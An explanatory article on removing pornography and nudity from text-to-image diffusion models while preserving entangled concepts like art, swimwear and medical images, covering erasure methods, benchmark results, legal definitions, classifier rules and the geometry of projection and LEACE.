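# Removing a concept such as pornography from an image generator without removing what is entangled with it

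## What does it mean to remove a concept from an image generator?

Concept erasure means changing a text-to-image generator, or how someone runs it, so that it stops producing one chosen concept but still produces everything else. This target concept may be a painter's style, a celebrity's face or pornography. Erasure is needed because developers train these generators on images and captions scraped from the web, and exhaustive filtering at that scale remains difficult, as *VisualErase* (2026) notes.

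Removing a concept requires both making it disappear and preserving the content that should stay. Pornography shares words, visual features and training images with ordinary bodies, women, medical pictures, paintings and the likenesses of real people. Because of this sharing, called entanglement, changing one concept changes the other. Damage to non-target concepts (the ones that should survive) is called over-erasure. Following a single prompt through a generator helps show why over-erasure is so hard to avoid.

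### From a prompt to a picture

Most of the research concerns latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Most erasure papers run their tests on Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator of this kind.

A text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder also mixes information between tokens, so in the prompt "cat on sofa", the embedding of "sofa" contains some information about the cat. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the token that marks the end of the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. Editing the embedding of one word therefore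 leaves information about the concept in the embeddings of the words around it.

The picture side works on compressed images. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, whose encoder squeezes a picture into a small grid of numbers (the latent) and whose decoder rebuilds the picture from it. They then trained a second network, the U-Net, on latents to which they had added random noise. Given the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the prompt embeddings $c$, the network predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared error

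$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added. To make a new picture, the generator starts from a latent of pure noise, predicts the noise in it, takes some of it away, and repeats this for, say, 50 steps. The decoder then turns the cleaned latent into pixels in one pass.

The order in which features appear during those steps matters for erasure. Lu and colleagues describe how portraits of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley both begin as a vague outline that could be anyone, and the identity appears only after a turning point. To remove one of the two men, it is therefore better to leave the early steps unchanged.

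The words reach the picture through cross-attention, a set of layers in the U-Net that compute

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Each region of the latent has a query (a row of $Q$). The layer multiplies each token's embedding by two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get the token's key and value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The product $QK^T$ scores how well each region matches each token, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from getting too large. Suppose that where the cat's head is forming, the scaled scores for "cat", "on" and "sofa" are 2, 0 and 1 (invented numbers). Softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The region receives 0.67 times the value vector of "cat", plus 0.09 times that of "on" and 0.24 times that of "sofa". Where the armrest is forming,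 "sofa" would get more weight than "cat". Averaging the weights over layers and steps gives a map for each word, and *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays such maps for "bear" and "bird" in another generator, Imagen.

Editing a model's cross-attention layers has two limitations. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are used for every word in the vocabulary, so a change made for "cat" can also shift the output for words with similar embeddings. And although the prompt enters the model through cross-attention, other layers can also help produce a concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The cross-attention contribution depended on the word, but the self-attention layers, through which regions of the image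 draw on one another, contributed to the features of a car in both.

One more piece of machinery, classifier-free guidance, turns up all over the erasure literature. At each step the generator predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}}=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}),\qquad \alpha>1.$$

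*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) gets both predictions from one network by randomly blanking the condition during training. (The paper writes the formula with a weight $w$, which equals $\alpha-1$.) Stronger guidance gives images that fit the prompt better and vary less. The bracket amounts to the model's estimate of what the prompt adds to the picture. Reversing its sign makes every step move away from the prompt, which is the starting point of several erasure methods. But the bracket holds everything the prompt adds, which for the word "nude" presumably includes skin, limbs and the shape of a human body.

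Later models keep much of this scheme and enlarge it. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder and made the U-Net three times larger. But erasure methods are still usually tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so most published numbers come from that old and rather small model.

### What counts as a concept

Research on concept removal uses the word "concept" broadly. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) defines it as any meaningful unit that the model can generate, including the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, freedom, violence and nudity. The examples in *GrOCE* (2025) include owls, Minions, a smile and running. The standard tests cover a narrower range. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) still relies on ten everyday object classes, artistic styles and up to 100 celebrities, all named things that an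 automatic classifier or a similarity score can check for.

Concepts with proper names seem to be much easier to remove. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) reports that proper nouns usually disappeared whichever method was used, whereas "cat" and "dog" were sometimes difficult to remove. Broad categories are even harder. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) grouped 79 kinds of object under 11 superclasses and wrote 5,056 prompts about them. After they erased a superclass such as "vehicle", subclasses such as "car" still appeared in more than 80% of cases, across six categories.

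Pornography has no proper name, and people and legal systems disagree about where it begins. Researchers mostly erase nudity instead. Lu and colleagues, for instance, targeted the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". These are much closer to a general category like "vehicle" than to a specific name like "Van Gogh", so the many successful erasures of Van Gogh are weak evidence that nudity can be erased.

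### Four places to intervene

A developer can act before training by filtering the data, which is in principle the most thorough option and also the most expensive. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to Gandikota and colleagues, and users complained that its image quality had suffered. The model still produced nudity. Gandikota and colleagues used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to draw inappropriate images from Stable Diffusion, and a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Lu and colleagues tested version 2.1 and found a smaller drop, from 743 detected body parts to 586. More than half of those 586 are armpits, bellies and feet, so neither count measures pornography specifically.

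Alternatively, the developer can block finished images. The safety checker that accompanies Stable Diffusion compares an embedding of the picture with embeddings of unwanted concepts and withholds the picture if the similarity passes a threshold. A third option is to steer during generation, with guidance that pushes each denoising step away from the target. The best-known system that does this is Safe Latent Diffusion. Blocking and steering take little compute, and they work as long as the provider controls how the model runs. But they don't change the weights, so a user who has a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

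The remaining option is to change the trained model's weights, which takes far less computation than retraining. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), Amara, Humayun and colleagues needed under an hour on a single A100 GPU to erase a concept with ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, and about four seconds with UCE, which computes new cross-attention weights directly from a formula. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent such an edit, even with access to the weights. Later authors are much less confident. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that edits tied to particular prompts fail to remove the broader concept. The term "concept erasure" covers both weight changes and steering.

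Erasure differs from machine unlearning, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because authors use the words loosely (one erasure method is called AdvUnlearn). Strictly, unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain items, such as photographs of a person who has invoked a legal right to be forgotten. This requires that the items can be listed, which is not possible for the images that taught a model what nudity looks like. As Gandikota and colleagues point out, the model may have learned this from a large and unknown part of the data.

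The two tasks also differ in what counts as success. An unlearned model can be compared, at least in principle, with the model one would get by retraining without the listed items. For erasure, somebody must decide what belongs to the concept before any such comparison is possible. Erasure also relies on a different assumption, which Xie and colleagues state explicitly: concepts are at least partly separate inside the model, so an edit can change one without changing the others.

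### Cat, kitten, tiger

Lu and colleagues set out three demands that have become the common vocabulary. Efficacy means that prompts containing the target phrase no longer produce the target. Generality means that synonyms and paraphrases no longer produce it either. Specificity means that for unrelated prompts the edited model's output stays close to the original's. To combine them, they take the harmonic mean

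$$H=\frac{3}{(1-A_e)^{-1}+A_s^{-1}+(1-A_g)^{-1}},$$

where $A_e$, $A_g$ and $A_s$ are the shares of images that a classifier assigns to the prompted concept for the erased word, its synonyms and the concepts that should stay. A harmonic mean punishes the weakest of the three, so a method cannot buy a good score by wrecking the model.

When Lu and colleagues erased "cat" with MACE, the classifier found a cat in 2% of the images prompted with "cat" and 4% of those prompted with its synonyms. It recognised 99% of the images of concepts meant to stay, and $H$ was 97.6 out of 100. But those concepts were the nine other classes of a standard image collection, such as trucks, ships, frogs and dogs, and included no other feline.

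Amara and colleagues filled that gap by erasing "cat" with five methods and then prompting for closely related concepts. They used more than ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt, and evaluated the images with CLIP. Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, they tested Receler and AdvUnlearn, which both train the model against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

| Images recognised as the prompted concept, % | cat (should go) | kitten (should go) | British shorthair (should go) | tiger (should stay) | panther (should stay) | house (should stay) |
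|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 47 | 94 | 42 | 100 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 64 | 90 | 68 | 100 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 15 | 100 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 45 | 86 | 45 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 37 | 99 | 77 | 100 |

Receler removes cats and kittens almost completely, but it also removes most tigers. AdvUnlearn preserves tigers but fails to remove kittens. ESD looks like the best compromise on kittens and tigers alone, but it also removes half of the panthers and leaves nearly half of the British shorthairs. Every method preserves houses, so a test on unrelated objects reveals little.

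One animal is a small sample. The averages over ten erased animals are less extreme, but they show the same conflict. UCE keeps the neighbours almost intact (83% recognised, against 85% for the unedited model), but 68% of the synonyms are still recognised. Receler cuts that figure to 20%, but it also lowers recognition of the neighbours to 65%.

The choice of neighbours can change $H$ a lot. $H$ for MACE drops from 97.6 to about 74 when the formula above uses Amara and colleagues' figures, with tiger, panther and lynx as the concepts that should stay. Some of that drop may come from a different set-up, because they used an empty prompt as the anchor concept (the harmless substitute to which some methods redirect the target), but much of it must come from testing tigers instead of trucks.

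*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the erasure methods ESD and UCE struggle to preserve synonyms of concepts that should stay. The baseline is weak, though, because even the unedited model's images for synonyms were classified correctly only 58.5% of the time.

Even with a better removal method, someone would have to decide what counts as part of the concept, because no model supplies that boundary. Amara and colleagues count "kitten" and "British shorthair" as paraphrases of "cat" that should also be removed, though one is a young cat and the other a breed, so neither is strictly a synonym. Saha and colleagues define the boundary formally, with the target and all its descendants in a tree of concepts forming the erase set and everything else forming the preserve set. That works for cars and red cars, but for nudity, Amara and colleagues had to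 choose by hand. They listed "naked body" as the paraphrase to remove and the Venus de Milo as the neighbour to keep.

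## What should go, and what should stay?

Nudity, sexually explicit content and pornography are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Nudity means that certain parts of the body are bare. Sexually explicit content shows a sexual act or presents the body in an openly sexual way, and the people in it may be mostly dressed. Pornography is material made to arouse its viewers. The Venus de Milo is partly nude without being explicit. A drawing of intercourse in a sex-education leaflet is explicit, but few people would call it pornographic. A fetish photograph can be pornographic even if everyone in it is fully clothed.

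A viewer can usually recognize nudity from the picture alone, but whether the picture is pornographic depends partly on why someone made it and where it appears. Pornography therefore has no fixed visual definition. This is a problem for concept erasure, because an erasure method can use only prompts, pixels and the model's internal activations.

### Purpose and community standards

Courts have also had trouble defining pornography. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the United States Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a cinema manager who had shown Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*. Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography, but wrote "I know it when I see it" and said the film didn't qualify. A classifier trained on labelled examples works in a somewhat similar way, since it sorts pictures without a written rule.

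*Miller v. California* (1973) gave American courts an actual test, though for obscenity, the narrower class of sexual material that free-speech law does not protect. A work is obscene only if it meets all three conditions:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthily sexual) interest;
- it shows sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way;
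- as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

British law on extreme pornography depends on purpose instead. Under the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, an image is pornographic if one must reasonably assume that it was produced "solely or principally for the purpose of sexual arousal". The act exempts films that the official classification body has passed, but an extract can lose that exemption if someone apparently cut it out for sexual arousal, even though its frames are identical to those in the film.

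None of this is easy to apply to an image generator. It produces single pictures, so there is usually no larger work to judge, and its users live in communities with very different standards. The user decides what a picture is for and may not say.

### Skin, sources and body parts

Software has mostly identified pornography through substitutes that a program can check. Forsyth (2002), in *Categorization of Images*, counted a picture as pornographic if it came from an adult website. His program looked for skin-coloured regions, then checked whether they were long, thin and arranged like limbs and a torso. It marked about 40% of the pornographic pictures, but also marked deserts, salads and barbecues, and often mistook pies for torsos. By his account, it was slightly better at finding puddings than naked people. Another program he describes looked for one large patch of skin. It found about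 70% of the pornographic pictures and wrongly marked 4% of the others, but it could not tell whether the skin belonged to a dog or whether a person was wearing a small bathing costume.

Forsyth expected programs to get better at finding naked people. He was much less hopeful about separating hard-core from soft-core pornography, because he doubted the terms had a clear meaning. He also thought no program could settle cases that depended on intention. One of his examples was a photograph made by joining two pictures, which led to a legal debate in Britain.

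Another weakness of defining pornography by its source is that pornographic films also contain images that are not pornographic. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, took one frame every five seconds from 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 harmless videos, after trimming the beginnings and ends. They still found that 11,150 of the frames labelled "not safe for work", roughly a tenth, were harmless. An erasure method that learned its target from such images would presumably also learn faces, sofas and clothed people as parts of the concept.

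Commercial moderation software now relies largely on visible body parts. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the published rules of a company that sells such software, includes a map of the body with areas marked as harmless, suggestive or explicit. Hive uses many separate classifiers, and each one makes its decision independently of the others. Applying three of its definitions to the same pictures gives quite different answers:

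| Picture | Broad explicit class | Realistic nudity | Sexual activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical statue with bare breasts | yes | no | no |
| Textbook drawing of genitals | yes | no | no |
| Nude selfie, no touching of genitals | yes | yes | no |
| Intercourse with no bare parts in view | yes | no | yes |
| Woman in a bikini | no (suggestive) | no | no |

A developer who wants to erase "sexual content" has to choose between these columns, and that choice determines whether the generator can still produce the statue. The rules also differ by sex, classing a woman's visible nipple as explicit but a man's bare chest as only suggestive.

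Even these rules are not based entirely on what is visible. Hive's broad class treats a frame from a pornographic film as clean if it shows no nudity or sexual content. But a separate class for sexual intent includes close-ups of faces from pornography, and it excludes some exposed body parts if the image is "non-pornographic in origin". The classifier receives only the image, so it can apply a rule about origin only when the image contains visible signs of where it came from.

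### Consent and the European ban

European law has recently added consent, a criterion that is even harder to see. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, one covering intimate images made without consent and the other covering child sexual abuse material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Council and the Parliament added both to the European Commission's original proposal. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

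The ban on intimate images covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It does not apply if the person has given free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent. Material can fall under the ban for nudity alone, without any sexual activity. A recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles) gives a list of intimate parts similar to the classes a nudity detector uses: the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.

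But the list covers only part of the test. If two people generate the same photorealistic nude, and the woman in it has consented to only one of these uses of the system, the ban applies to only one of the images. If the face belongs to nobody, there is no identifiable person, and the image falls outside this prohibition. Whether a face belongs to someone is a fact about the world, and a model can at best compare the face with those it has learned.

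Realism, at least, has visible signs. Under the recital, a depiction is realistic if the face, voice or body seems credible, even if the setting is absurd or the body does not match the real person's. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies do not count. The ban also does not cover edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act, such as brightening an existing photograph.

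The prohibition on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent and uses the definition in a 2011 directive. The regulation allows defences under national law, for example for police work and for testing whether a system complies.

Neither prohibition requires developers to erase nudity from their models. According to the recital, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system intended for the prohibited material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters. The list does not mention editing a model's weights to remove a concept, but it is open-ended, so such an edit could presumably count.

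How much to remove depends partly on how the model is released. A company that runs its own generator can ask for proof of consent before making an image. A developer who gives away the weights can't do that, so they would probably have to remove more than the law prohibits, such as all realistic nudes of real people.

What counts as "adequate" is still partly undecided. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

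### Hard cases

A rule based on body parts can wrongly catch pictures of breastfeeding. Under Hive's definitions, a picture of a nursing mother counts as female nudity if the nipple or areola is visible. Sarridis and colleagues tested two commercial detectors, Google Vision and DeepAI, and both wrongly flagged a breastfeeding image and a wrestling image. The comparison used only four pictures, all chosen to be difficult, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

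Sarridis and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They ran their first detector over 99.2 million Flickr images and collected those it scored above 0.8 for "not safe for work". Nearly all of these were harmless, so they retrained the detector with them as counterexamples. The score for a basket of eggs dropped from 0.79 to 0.0016, and the new version classified the breastfeeding image correctly. A detector can therefore learn to separate breastfeeding from pornography, but someone first has to supply the right harmless examples.

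**Medical images** include diagrams, mammograms and clinical photographs, which need to be handled differently from one another. Hive's realistic class excludes nudity in medical and textbook diagrams but would seem to include a clinical photograph of genitals. The European Union permits intimate medical images with the person's consent. In exceptional cases, it also permits their use without consent when medical professionals need the image for diagnosis or treatment and the patient cannot consent, as in an emergency. The same scan could therefore be lawful in a hospital and prohibited elsewhere.

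**Classical art** is easier to separate from pornography when it doesn't look like a photograph. Hive's realistic class excludes classical paintings and sculptures, and the European ban does not cover non-realistic artistic nudes. Photographic nudes are harder. Hive treats photorealistic art like photographs, so it puts an art photographer's nude in the same class as an amateur's nude snapshot. A rule that kept all paintings would also keep those that show sexual acts.

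**Swimwear** is legally simple, since the European ban doesn't cover pictures that reveal no intimate parts or sexual activity. Hive marks it as suggestive but gives it a separate class so that a platform can allow it. Swimwear can be hard to tell apart from nudity, because a bikini picture can differ from a nude by a few small patches of cloth, and Hive's swimwear class ranges from one-piece suits to microbikinis.

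The two kinds of rule conflict perhaps most sharply over childbirth. A birth scene may show the body parts that a detector is built to find, so a rule based on body parts would flag it, but a rule based on sexual purpose would allow it because people rarely film births to arouse an audience.

**Bathing** and other private scenes can raise privacy concerns without being sexual. A nonsexual picture of an adult in the shower still falls under the ban if it realistically shows an identifiable person's intimate parts without their consent. Children need a stricter rule. Hive classes unclothed babies and toddlers as clean, which makes sense for software that screens family photographs. A generator has no such photographs to preserve, so its developer can exclude all nudity of minors without losing much.

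### Words with other meanings

Some of the words developers use to name the target, such as MACE's "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", also have ordinary uses. Astronomers describe planets as visible to the naked eye, "nude" is a colour of lipstick and shoes, and the naked mole-rat is a rodent. "Breast" appears in recipes and in leaflets about cancer screening. A prompt such as "fully clothed, no nudity" contains a target word even though the user wants the opposite.

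Prompts that suggest nudity without using any of the four target words are just as common a problem. Centuries of paintings connect "bathers", "Venus" and "life class" with bare bodies. A list of forbidden words is therefore a poor definition of a class of pictures, although a method may be able to use the difference between the embeddings of "naked" in "naked eye" and "naked man". The definition should describe what the images may show and use prompts only as examples.

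### A written specification

People who write moderation rules for a living tend to divide a compound concept into simpler parts and list what each part includes and excludes. They then look for borderline pictures that the first draft doesn't settle. This takes time because the pictures most similar to a known example are often not borderline.

For pornography, the parts might be which body areas are visible, what the people are doing, whether the image is realistic, and whether it shows a child or a real person. Purpose and consent have to drop out, because a model's weights cannot record them. One possible specification for an openly released generator looks like this:

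| Remove | Keep | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual acts, whether photographed, painted or animated | Clothed people in ordinary poses | Non-sexual photographic nudes of adults, such as a life model or someone in the bath |
| Nude adults in openly sexual poses | Swimwear, sportswear and shirtless men | Lingerie advertising |
| Any nudity or sexual content involving someone who looks under 18 | Breastfeeding, childbirth and medical images of adults who are not real people | Sex-education drawings of sexual acts |
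| Realistic nude or sexual images of real people | Non-sexual nudes in painting and sculpture; clothed likenesses of real people | Nude figures in photorealistic paintings |

Birth scenes include newborns, so the specification should say that the baby appears wrapped. The rule for real people is deliberately broader than European law, since it removes even images the person would have consented to.

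If the first undecided case, non-sexual photographic nudes of adults, moves to the "remove" column, the method has to separate bare intimate parts from covered ones in most photographs. A detector can check this, though imperfectly, and "a clothed person" is a sensible anchor concept. Breastfeeding, childbirth and medical images become exceptions that the method must recognise from their surroundings, such as a baby or a clinic.

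If the same case moves to "keep", bare skin no longer separates what should go from what should stay. A picture of a life model and a pornographic picture may show the same body parts, but they differ in the act, the pose and the framing. Erasing the words "nudity" and "naked" would now damage content that should stay. Suppose an edited model produces 100 pictures from prompts for a life-drawing class, and a detector finds bare intimate parts in 90 of them. Those 90 pictures would be failures under the first specification but correct outputs under the second.

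Keeping non-sexual nudes also makes it harder to protect real people. A model that cannot produce any photographic nudes cannot put a celebrity's face on a nude body. If the model can still draw both the body and the face, the removal method has to prevent the combination without removing either.

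## Why is sexual content tangled with other content inside a model?

Sexual content overlaps inside an image generator with content that should stay, such as pictures of life models, for three reasons. The generator learns from words and visual features that occur together on web pages, and nobody sorted this training data to separate life models from pornography. Its text encoder then mixes the words of each prompt. Its layers also have far fewer dimensions than there are concepts to represent.

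### Words and pictures that occur together

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, audited LAION-400M, a public collection of about 414 million web images and the text attached to them. When they searched it for the harmless words "Asian", "Nigerian", "Aunty", "Mummy" and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), every search returned pictures that clearly came from pornographic sites. Some results were doctored images of female celebrities. Stable Diffusion was trained on part of LAION-5B, a larger collection in the same series as LAION-400M.

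The search tool could have caused some of this, so they also counted captions. Of the 37,769 captions with the word "Latina", 28.2% had a term such as "porn", "sex", "hot" or "adult" in their text or the web address. The share was 34.1% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 16.4% for "Nun".

These figures are rough because "adult nun costume" would count as sexual, and if the program looked for the letters anywhere in the text, "hot" would match every "photo". There is also no comparison figure for "man" or "priest". The collection's own automatic label marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" entries as unsafe for work. The true share probably lies between the two estimates.

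Birhane and colleagues also found harmless pictures with sexual captions. A model trained on such pairs learns to connect sexual words with ordinary images, so the overlap runs in both directions.

These associations also appear in trained models. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested nine versions of CLIP. They collected 20 pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives, none of them sexually suggestive. They measured how much closer each model placed each picture to sexual descriptions, such as "person to kiss", than to descriptions of the job. They divided the difference between the women's and men's averages by the standard deviation over all the pictures. By convention, a result of 0.8 is a large effect.

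The women's pictures were significantly closer to the sexual descriptions in eight of the nine models for executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from the CLIP model ViT-L/14, where the effect was 1.11 for doctors, 0.68 for executives and about zero for scientists. This is only indirect evidence about the generator, because the test compares pictures with text and Stable Diffusion uses only the text half of CLIP. But Wolfe and colleagues found a similar pattern in the generator itself. When they prompted it for "an 18 year old girl", a detector classed 42% of the images as sexualised, while the rate for boys never exceeded 9% at any age they tried.

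Clothing can affect features unrelated to sex. Wolfe and colleagues used standardised photographs of ten women, each posing in a black shirt and in a black bra with the same range of expressions. In most of the models, words for anger fitted the clothed pictures better. But ViT-L/14 showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, so this overlap may not matter much for Stable Diffusion.

### Data filtering as an experiment

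If the data links women with sexual content, a filter for sexual pictures should remove more pictures of women than of men. OpenAI found this effect by accident, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022). It trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on data without the pictures that its classifiers had marked as violent or sexual. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced mostly men, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

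OpenAI then counted words in the captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. (A later passage in the post swaps the two figures, but the surplus of men in the generated pictures fits the original order.)

The caption counts and the change in the pictures were measured, but the explanation is a hypothesis. OpenAI suggested that the data showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that its classifiers might also be biased. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't show how much of the 14% came from the sexual-content filter, because the violence filter ran at the same time.

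Part of the damage came from OpenAI setting its filters to miss as little prohibited content as possible. They removed about 5% of the data, most of which did not violate the company's policy. To compensate, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. For example, if a picture was of a kind four times as common in the original data as in the filtered data, it counted four times. This reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1% each. But reweighting can only amplify pictures that remain after filtering, so it can't compensate for a filter that removes every photograph of breastfeeding.

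For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. Some of the earlier loss therefore seems to have come from defining the target too broadly, which a narrower definition can fix.

The complaints about image quality in Stable Diffusion 2.0 are harder to interpret because the developers changed both the training data and the text encoder. Removing nudes from the data may have caused any badly drawn bodies, but this remains a conjecture without a comparison model that differs only in the filter.

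### How a word spreads through a prompt

The text encoder can mix concepts even if the training data is perfectly balanced. CLIP's encoder has an architecture based on the language model GPT-2 and processes text from left to right, so each token's embedding takes in information from the tokens before it but none from those after it. In "a nude statue beside a nurse", the embeddings of "statue", "beside" and "nurse" can all carry some information about nudity, whereas in "a nurse beside a nude statue" the embedding of "nurse" can't, because "nurse" comes before "nude".

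A word's embedding depends only on that word and the ones before it, so "naked" has the same embedding in "the naked eye" and "the naked man". The embeddings differ only at "eye" and "man" and at the end marker that follows. Editing the embedding of "naked" therefore affects prompts about naked-eye astronomy as much as prompts about nudity. A method can tell the two meanings apart only by using the later embeddings.

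During training, CLIP compares the picture with only one vector from the text, the one at the end marker, so that vector has to summarise the whole prompt. This helps explain why the generator still drew a puppy after Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end marker.

Context also makes it harder to define a concept's embedding. Wolfe and colleagues note that the wording around a description can change how well it matches a picture, so they put each description into five templates, such as "a photo of a ...". A developer who wants a single vector for "nudity" also has to choose the wording around it, and the vector will depend on that choice.

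### More concepts than dimensions

Each token embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers. A 768-dimensional space has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but people can ask for many thousands of concepts, so the directions for some concepts must overlap.

Suppose a model represents three concepts in a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. It could place the concepts as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees to one another, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A unit, or neuron, that responds to the horizontal coordinate then responds to all three concepts, positively to the first and negatively to the other two. Switching it off changes all three, even if they are unrelated. The training loss measures only how well the model predicts noise, so it doesn't reward a generator for giving each concept its own unit.

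The argument proves that some overlap is unavoidable, but not which concepts overlap or by how much. Researchers try to undo this overlap with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of thousands.

### What a projection removes

The simplest way to erase a direction is to project it out. If $t$ is the target direction, with length 1, and $x$ is any other vector, the projection is

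$$x'=x-(x\cdot t)\,t.$$

Suppose the target is (1, 0) and a non-target concept is (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Their dot product is 0.6, so the projection subtracts (0.6, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8). The squared length falls from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36%. In general, the projection removes a share of the squared length equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Chance overlap between two concepts causes little loss when one is removed. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, so projecting out one removes, on average, about 0.13% of the other's squared length. Larger losses should mostly come from concepts that have something in common, such as nudity and swimwear.

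Later layers may work well with a shorter vector, so losing 36% of the squared length does not mean that 36% of the pictures fail. But those layers can't recover a distinction that the projection has removed. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) both become (0, 0.8). If they represented a nude life model and the same model in a dressing gown, the generator could no longer distinguish between the two.

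We also can't tell from the geometry whether the shared part should be removed. If (0.6, 0.8) represents "woman", the 0.6 might be a sexual association from the web data, which most people would be glad to lose, or the shape of a human body, which the generator needs.

### LEACE and its guarantee

In practice, developers have to estimate the target direction from labelled examples, and the coordinates of real embeddings are usually correlated. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) derives the smallest edit that hides a concept from every linear classifier, which is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Belrose and colleagues developed the method for language models, but the mathematics applies to any set of vectors.

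The method relies on the fact that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a label exactly when the embeddings have the same average in every labelled group. Replacing every embedding with its group's average cannot increase a linear classifier's expected error, for the usual (convex) measures of error. If all the groups have the same average, the replaced embeddings are identical, so the classifier gives the same answer every time, and no linear classifier can do better than a constant answer on the original embeddings.

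The formula for the edit is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding. The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. $P$ then picks out the part that is correlated with the label, $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$.

LEACE changes embeddings less on average than the plain projection does, as a small example shows. Suppose embeddings have a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Sexual and non-sexual pictures differ on average only in the horizontal coordinate. The projection sets that coordinate to zero, while LEACE replaces it with its predicted value given the vertical coordinate, which is 0.6 times the vertical coordinate. An embedding at (0.6, 0.8) therefore moves to (0, 0.8)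 under the projection and to (0.48, 0.8) under LEACE. Both methods give the two groups equal averages, but the average squared change over all the data is 1 for the projection and 0.64 for LEACE.

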